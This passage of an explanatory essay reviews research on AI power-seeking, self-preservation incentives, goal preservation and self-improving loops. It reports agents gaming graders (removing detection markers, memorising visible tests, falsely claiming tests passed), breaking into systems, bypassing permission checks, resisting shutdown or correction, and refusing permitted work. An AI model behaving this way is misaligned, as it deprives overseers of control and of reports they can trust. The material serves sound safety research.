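where $s'$ is a different system, $g'$ is a different goal, and $E$ averages over cases. With a navigation app, a different app may choose different streets, and a different destination takes the driver somewhere else. Both numbers are high, and the driver has lost nothing important. The warning sign is a fall in $C_{\text{person}}$, when people ask for something different and get much the same result. For a government, the equivalent test is whether the decisions of its automated departments change after voters elect a party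 with different policies.

A person can score well on this test and still get bad results, so researchers would also need to compare outcomes with and without the system, judged by the person's own standards. They could plant errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and include some that benefit the system's operator at the user's expense. They could withdraw the system for a while and measure how well people cope or how easily they can switch to another. Doctors who can no longer make a diagnosis without an AI are less able to reject its advice, even if the advice is good.

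Whether people can reverse a loss of influence needs to be measured separately from the size of the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1, but points out that a low score describes only the present. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Estimating whether they have one requires following the same workplaces and institutions for years, starting while people still do the work, because later there will be no human performance to compare with.

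## Why power could help with many goals, and how far the argument reaches

The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require any AI to seek power. According to an older argument, though, capable AI systems would tend to seek it because money, computing time, access and information help with almost any goal. Suppose a company tells a software agent to cut its electricity bill. Getting administrator rights, buying more computing time and keeping itself running could all help the agent do this, even though nobody asked it to do any of them.

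### The instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His list starts with self-improvement and later includes protecting the system's goals from change, protecting the system itself from harm, and acquiring resources.

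The usual form of the idea is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that certain means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

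The argument doesn't require a system to want power for its own sake. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns. They file them because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they want.

Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, people cannot infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence, but may still be able to predict some of the means it will use. These predictions are imprecise, since a very capable agent may get resources in ways that nobody has thought of. It may also leave resources alone if they take too much effort to acquire or if equally powerful rivals already hold them. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how rivalry between such agents would affect these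 predictions.

### Self-improvement as a means

An agent that makes better decisions is more likely to achieve its goal, so Bostrom expects many agents to value improvements in their own intelligence. The electricity agent would save more money if it learned to forecast demand better. But intelligence requires time, effort and storage, and an agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom thinks self-improvement would be most valuable to an agent whose goals have no natural limit and which could become the first superintelligence, because it might then be able to shape the whole future.

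Omohundro was less cautious. In a talk about his paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he called trying to keep such systems from improving themselves a "hopeless task." He suggested that a system that couldn't change its own code might build another program to do the computations for it.

His thesis concerns systems that would start or extend a self-improvement loop themselves because it helps them reach some other goal. Today's self-improving recommenders are not evidence for or against it. YouTube's ranking model gets better because engineers built an improvement loop and keep it running, and it would get better even if that were of no use to the model.

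### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and they define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R \sim D}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

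Here $s$ is the agent's state and $R$ is a reward function drawn from a distribution $D$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$. $V^{*}_{R}$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

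Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the others. After a permanent shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever and can expect an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3. With $k$ states to pick from, its power is $k/(k+1)$. Each extra option adds less than the one before, so the second adds 1/6 but the tenth adds only 1/110.

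Power in this sense also depends on what the agent knows how to do. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five final states, two of which an agent is unlikely to find by trial and error. With the same rewards as before, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Learning to reach the three easy states raises its power to 3/4, and learning to reach all five raises it to 5/6. An agent can therefore gain power by improving itself, even if nothing else in the world changes.

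### What "most reward functions" means

The theorem builds on a simple piece of counting. Suppose an agent has two moves. One shuts it down, which leads to a single outcome, and the other keeps it running and lets it choose among $k$ outcomes. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so treat the values of all $k+1$ outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is therefore best with probability $1/(k+1)$, and

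$$P(\text{the best outcome requires staying on}) = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This probability is 2/3 if staying on leaves two outcomes open and 9/10 if it leaves nine. The formula matches the one for power only because the rewards in that example were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different distribution would change the agent's power, which is an average reward, but not this probability.

Turner and colleagues' theorem does not need random draws. Take any three values, such as 10, 5 and 0, and list every way to assign them to shutdown and two other outcomes, A and B:

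| Shutdown | A | B | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its value with A's or B's makes that outcome best instead. Staying on is therefore best in four of the six possible orderings of the three outcomes.

In a larger environment, the argument requires a *symmetry*: the futures available after one move must include a relabelled copy of those available after the other. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the move with more futures as favour the move with fewer. "Most reward functions" refers only to this count, which weights every rearrangement equally, including those that no company would ever train a system to pursue. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers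 try to choose good reward functions.

Usually only a minority of reward functions favour shutdown, because it is a single state that the agent can never leave. For agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run, Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent can reach several other states and stay in them. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's score.

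Seeking power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. Suppose a long road leads to a junction from which a traveller can reach three towns, while a short road leads straight to two of them. In an example with this structure, Turner and colleagues calculate that the position with three options has a power of 3/4 and the one with two has a power of 2/3. But the long road is best only for a traveller who prefers the third town, which happens a third of the time.

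The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly in a world with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would collect resources at other agents' expense, but the theorem does not show this.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real systems don't choose perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replace perfect choice with a weaker condition. A decision procedure takes some setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from $A$ to $B$. If $n$ different rearrangements always do this and never produce the same new setting twice, then

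$$\#\{\theta : \text{favours } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta : \text{favours } A\},$$

where the count covers all rearrangements of one setting. In the table above, $A$ is shutdown, $B$ contains the other two outcomes, and $n$ is 2. A procedure that always shuts down, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a deep-learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards would have made it leave. A better explorer might stay in that room to collect a key because the key is worth more than a sword in another room. If the designers swap the two values, it will leave to get the sword. The better algorithm is retargetable because it can reach both items, so changing the rewards changes which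 one it collects.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this holds generally, and that more capable training methods will produce stronger tendencies to seek power. In their view, the systems of 2022 were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to resist their designers. That limitation offers less reassurance as agents improve.

Training also shapes which goals a system ends up with. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit what an agent did in training, which they call the *training-compatible goal set*. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored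 it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent is in a situation unlike any in its training and can shut down. We can't tell from its training behaviour how it values states it never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar can swap the value of shutdown with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to, and the resulting goal still fits the training. If there are $n$ of these recurring states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

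Shutdown is at a disadvantage in this model because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that the agent can enter immediately and stay in forever is worth ten times its reward per step. The agent would prefer shutdown to that state only if the shutdown reward were more than ten times as large as the state's reward per step.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal at all, cares enough about the future, has no negative rewards, and cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. Their most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. This treats the value of shutdown in the new situation as unrelated to anything the agent learned earlier. An agent that stopped when told to in thousands of training situations would probably carry some of that habit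 into a new one. CoinRun shows that a learned goal can carry over in the wrong way, but the agent's behavior was hardly random, since it still ran to the end of the level as it had in training.

### When the thesis predicts behaviour

The theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Krakovna and Kramar both assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney drops that assumption and instead gives the agent a utility for each final outcome. The agent's choices determine which *lotteries* it can get, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

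Tarsney then considers an agent with random goals. The process that generates them treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between everything. How strongly such an agent leans towards power depends on what "a wider range" means:

| The more powerful position | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Offers every lottery the other does, and more | More than half |
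| Offers every lottery the other does, with room to improve on each in every direction | Practically certain |
| Offers a wider range once someone relabels the outcomes | At least half |
| Offers room to improve in every direction once someone relabels the outcomes | More than half |

Extra money or computing power comes closest to the second row, if it makes an agent more effective at anything the agent might try. Survival usually fits there too, because an agent that stays on can normally get the same result as one that has been shut down by doing nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can then rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose.

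The proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With the power to veto, an agent rules out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. With the power to promote, it raises the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome except one is certain to get an outcome it likes if it can veto, and has about a 92% chance if it can promote. An agent that likes only one outcome has about an 11% chance of getting it with a veto and a 25% chance with promotion. So predicting which power an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

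The prediction is easier to make if an agent has a real chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, nothing is better than absolute power, however easy or hard the agent is to please, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is most informative about superhuman agents that could dominate the world, and much less informative about agents in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people today can't get anything like absolute power, and seeking power brings risks and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

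Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but are so deferential that they would accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is common. But the theorems about keeping options open don't include this step from gaining power to competing for it.

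### Useful does not mean pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's definition combines the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals with the claim that they will pursue it. The first doesn't imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument that AI could be catastrophic needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

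Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem establishes neither claim about pursuit and shows at most that many agents would avoid shutdown. That explains why a system already trying to disempower people might be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. The theorem also suggests that many agents would keep their options open, but the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

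One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the theorem counts states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either engineers can remove the danger by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as equivalent, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

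The problem comes from assuming, as the $k/(k+1)$ example does, that each outcome's value is drawn separately. If the agent values all the dream states equally, they share one draw, and a thousand of them are no more likely to include the best outcome than one would be. Likewise, if the agent is indifferent between all nine outcomes of staying on, the chance that staying on is best drops from 9/10 to 1/2. The count should therefore include only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. This deals with Dreamland, but it requires some knowledge of the agent's goal, which the counting argument was meant to avoid.

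For many goals, though, Bostrom's original argument for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on counting, so Dreamland doesn't affect it. The electricity agent can't cut next month's bill if someone switches it off tonight, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown unless another system would do the job as well.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about how an agent will act by rearranging its values. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap these numbers on paper, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

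Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best formal reply to Thorstad's objection, because it only allows rearrangements that leave the agent's behaviour in training unchanged. An agent that learned in training to help old ladies instead of robbing them keeps those values in the situations it trained on. But the theorem still treats the agent's values in new situations as randomly drawn, so the objection still applies there.

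### What agents have pursued so far

Another argument for expecting catastrophic power-seeking is that training may give systems the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens but thinks the known examples are too mild to support the argument and often involve very simple systems. One game-playing agent learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad expects systems with broad training to make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

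This shows that GPT-4o could answer an easy moral question correctly, which is weak evidence about what an agent will do when it has trouble completing a task. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, has better evidence. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that METR and the research group Redwood Research found agents had worked together for days to trick the scoring system.

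So at least some agents do pursue access and information that nobody granted them when these are useful for their task. This counts against Thorstad's expectation that a good grasp of human instructions will keep systems from such behaviour. It gives much less support to the stronger claim. METR said in its June report that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July incident came later, but its agents were pursuing a short-term goal, which was to get credit on a test. The incident also doesn't show that agents with a wide range of goals would do the same, since these agents were all working on the same kind of task.

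Researchers can also test for such tendencies directly. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies versions of the language model OLMo-3 from successive points in its training. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of power-seeking reasoning, and answers that score at least 0.5 count as power-seeking. Comparing the versions could show whether training makes such reasoning more common. But the test measures what a model writes, so it has the same weakness as Thorstad's question to GPT-4o, and it is generally difficult to infer goals from behaviour.

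### How far an agent would go

Suppose an agent can expect a utility of $u_0$ if it carries on as it is. It could instead try to gain power, which would give it $u_P$ if it succeeded and $u_F$ if it failed. If the chance of failure is $p$, the attempt is worth making when

$$(1-p)\,u_P + p\,u_F > u_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{u_P - u_0}{u_P - u_F},$$

provided that success is better than failure. An agent with $u_0 = 0.6$, $u_P = 0.9$ and $u_F = 0$ would accept up to a one-in-three chance of failure. If it could already expect 0.85, it would accept only about one in eighteen.

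Thorstad is different because he counts the harm to the bank and its customers. For him, a successful robbery would be worse than doing nothing ($u_P < u_0$), so he would not rob the bank even if he were certain to succeed. An agent could also object to seeking power as such, whatever it might gain. Tarsney allows for this but argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. Developers do know something about an agent's goals, since they choose what to train for, though they can't be sure the training worked.

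The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't supply any of the numbers in this calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the thesis by treating the chance that people will override an agent as a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. This argument has an advantage over the counting arguments because it needs no assumption about which goals are common. But the paper concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

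*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to worry that training might not remove a strong incentive to seek power. Suppose a system already has a far-reaching goal that its developers don't want. While it expects them to penalise bad behaviour, it has reason to behave well. It therefore earns high rewards, and training may reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. The system might then seek power once it recognised that training was over. This explains how such a goal could survive training, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

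Tarsney's point about absolute power is the strongest reply to Thorstad on how far agents would go. An agent that doesn't want to rule the world for its own sake might still try to if it had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, could otherwise achieve little of what it wanted, and cared too little about people to be deterred by the harm. Thorstad is right that the theorems give no reason to think most agents will meet the last condition, but the danger doesn't depend on most agents meeting it. Tarsney notes that there would be more than enough reason to worry if the first system with a realistic chance at such power were as likely as not to seek it.

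## What repeated self-improvement does to goals and safeguards

An agent that changes itself to serve a goal risks creating a version that pursues something else. Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their goals for this reason. A company that runs an improvement loop takes a similar risk with its safeguards, since an update that raises the system's score may weaken a protection that the score doesn't measure. Later updates then build on any flaws that earlier ones introduced.

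### Changing only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied statements that refer to themselves.

At the start, one part of the program acts in the world and another searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$. It generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that

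$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the change. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so it won't accept a small gain now that would prevent a larger one.

These rewrites can be extensive. The machine could speed up its own proof searcher, or replace its utility function if the replacement scores higher under the old one. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends the first ten years building faster hardware. If its reward were proportional to computing speed, this would increase its total reward as long as the new hardware was more than about 11% faster. In an environment that rewards pressing one button forever, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

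The proof protects the utility function as written, which may differ from what the designers meant. A Gödel machine that ran the news app, and whose utility was minutes spent reading, would change itself only in ways it could prove increased the expected minutes. It would also have to ignore any improvement whose value it couldn't prove because its axioms were too weak or it ran out of time.

### When an agent keeps its goal

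In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked when an agent that could change its own goal would choose to do so. At each step, their agent picks both an action in the world and the policy it will follow from then on, based on how it values the future.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent would win six of its next ten games if it left itself alone, but only one if winning no longer mattered to it. Three types of agent would value the change differently:

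| Agent | How it values the change | Change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how it will play afterwards | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal and then only has to prevent anyone from reversing the change. In the worst case it becomes what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which could be hard to stop, though another hedonistic agent might not care whether people switched it off. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may ruin itself by accident, while the realistic agent keeps its goal as it is.

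In symbols, a realistic agent with history $h$ values an action $a$ and a new policy $\pi'$ at

$$Q(h, a, \pi') = E\big[u(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi'}(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history after the action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V^{\pi'}$ is the value of following the new policy. The present utility function $u$ does all the scoring, but the new policy determines what happens. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by its original utility function.

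Despite this result, the agent could still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Goal preservation also makes a mistaken goal harder to fix. Judged by the agent's current utility function, a designer's correction makes things worse, so the agent has a reason to resist it. Whether goal preservation is desirable therefore depends on the goal, and it could be a serious fault in a system trained on a proxy.

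The news app's ranker never makes this choice, because the company's loop selects which update to install. Ordinary learning methods such as Q-learning don't count as self-modification in this model either, because the agent follows the same learning rule throughout.

### When small mistakes add up

The theorem assumes an agent that always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the most value it can have lost by step $t$, looking ahead from that step, is roughly

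$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts future harm. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss of 1 that lies 22 steps ahead counts as about 0.1 today, so an agent with an error margin of 0.1 may accept a self-modification that causes it. By step 45, the worst-case loss reaches 10, which is the most the agent could achieve from any step.

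An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, or slightly wrong beliefs, also loses value, but its loss doesn't grow over time, because it keeps its original goal. Tětek and colleagues show that a small limit on the error at each step doesn't guarantee a small error over a long run. They don't predict that real agents will deteriorate as fast as theirs, which can change anything about itself at any moment and which nobody corrects.

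### What an automatic test can guarantee

In most improvement loops, a test decides which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call this test a gate and ask that it accept every improvement and reject every other change. They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee both for every possible program.

For the proof, suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. Someone then proposes a program $q$ that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

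$$\text{output of } q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q. \end{cases}$$

The gate is wrong either way, because $q$ is no better than the current program if accepted and a real improvement if rejected. Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that use randomness and are wrong at most a third of the time, and to systems that only have to find one improvement among many proposals. Keeping the gate's code secret makes $q$ harder to write, but the guarantee still fails.

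The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, and it doesn't prevent programs from improving. Either guarantee alone is easy to get, since a gate can avoid accepting false improvements by rejecting everything, or avoid missing real ones by accepting everything. A Gödel machine is more useful than either of these gates. It accepts no false improvements if its axioms are right, but it misses infinitely many real ones.

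Both guarantees return if the gate has a finite number of candidates and uses a score that it can compute within a time limit. It can then test them all, and a candidate that tries to run the whole gate inside itself runs out of time. But the guarantees now apply only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs for which this score rises while the real one falls. With ten tasks, the original program solves all of them, but too slowly to pass the test. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

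| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate in this example misses slow successes because the evaluation ends before they appear, even though nothing is trying to fool it. The researchers propose occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. For the news app, this would mean checking now and then whether readers who got the new rankings are still subscribers a year later, even if the weekly test still measures minutes.

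### Replacing proof with testing

Proving that a change to a modern AI system will help is practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore built a system that tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

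1. It picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200 in all.
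4. Any new agent that works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file. Another had it try several solutions and use a language model to choose among them.

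These gains weren't specific to one model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The archive also mattered, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that better agents were also better editors. The main system is recursively self-improving in a limited sense, because its agents rewrite the code that produces later edits but can't change the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

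That comparison shows that letting the editor change helped over a whole run, but not how much better the editor became, because the late editor also had better code to work on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend giving an early and a late version of the editor the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing the results. They examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison. Only 22% of the 90 reran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. Although there is good evidence that these systems get better at their tasks, there is much less evidence that they get better at improving themselves.

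### A perfect score without the improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine also showed how a loop can satisfy its test without fixing the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its supposed result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault and scored it from 0 to 2.

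Each time an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring code counted this as an imitated tool call. The researchers hid this scoring code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented results, but the model could still invent them. A loop that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen this agent over the one that had partly solved the problem. Hiding the scoring code from agents made such tricks less common but did not eliminate them.

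*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports one case of this. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured something similar across 30 large programming tasks. They gave coding agents a written specification and tests of individual features. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

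Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap.

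Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad, because a programmer who honestly tries to build a database may also write features that fail when used together. Still, a loop that selects programs by visible tests will keep the faulty program whatever the reason for the fault.

### How unsafe changes survive

Gong and colleagues use variation, selection and inheritance, as in biological evolution, to explain why unsafe behaviour persists. They compare two coding agents that find the same way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. If developers then train a new model on records of that work, the model may learn the workaround too.

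Variation produced the shortcut in both agents, but only the second agent's shortcut was selected and inherited. The evaluator rewarded finishing the task without checking permissions, and the stored skill carried the behaviour forward. Deleting the skill later might not remove the behaviour, because the new model would already have learned from it. An agent can also store a behaviour that was safe when it learned it but leave out the conditions that made it safe.

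In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how agents' safety changed as the agents improved themselves in several ways, without anyone trying to corrupt them.

In the *memory* test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving SWE-bench tasks and writing down strategies that worked. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but refused only 54.4% when given its notes. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining 25% of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. The model's weights hadn't changed, so a developer who tested it without its notes would have found no problem.

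An agent can also learn a bad rule from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent had to handle a new request with access to its past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose what had worked best before even though it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent, whose records suggested that users liked reassurance, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers invented these histories, the 60% figure doesn't measure how often real memories mislead agents. The results do show that an agent can, without retraining, pick up the bias towards approval described earlier.

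For *tools*, the researchers tested agents that write and reuse their own small programs, and agents that download tools from the internet. Agents built on leading models wrote and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. They failed to spot and reject malicious tools nearly 93% of the time.

The researchers also studied *self-training*, in which models set their own exercises and learn from their attempts. Safety fell in every model that trained on data it had generated. When the researchers ran one such method for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. A separate agent, which had learned to use a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites.

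These loops measured success at coding or other tasks, so they did not select against the loss of a safeguard, though none of them rewarded the agents for becoming less safe.

### Old scores and unsafe programs

A safeguard can also fail because the world changes after the test. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that need permission before they act. The original program asked for permission before every protected action. Language models then edited it to reduce its running costs. One edited version stored the answer and asked again only when the permission's version number changed. It passed all the tests and cost less to run.

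The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which someone further up the chain could withdraw without changing that version number. The more efficient program kept acting without permission, while the original still worked correctly because it checked for permission every time.

To test whether an improvement loop would recover, researchers ran 48 histories with existing software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. In 22 of them, the loop kept an unsafe program to the end, even though the archive contained a correct alternative each time. The archive ranked programs by their scores on the old tests, where the unsafe program still scored best.

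All 22 cases came from histories in which GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing. In a related experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed by refusing work they had permission to do.

### Why rechecking and rollback helped

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then updated the scores in the archive using the new tests and let the search continue. They compared this with the same number of edits under the old scores. "Fully correct" here means that a program takes no unauthorised action and also completes all the work it has permission to do:

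| Final programs, out of 48 | Old scores | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

Rechecking worked because the loop already had good programs but had ranked a bad one above them. Correcting the ranking let the loop replace the unsafe program before writing any new code. Rechecking finds only the faults that its own tests cover, as the three remaining failures on the independent tests show.

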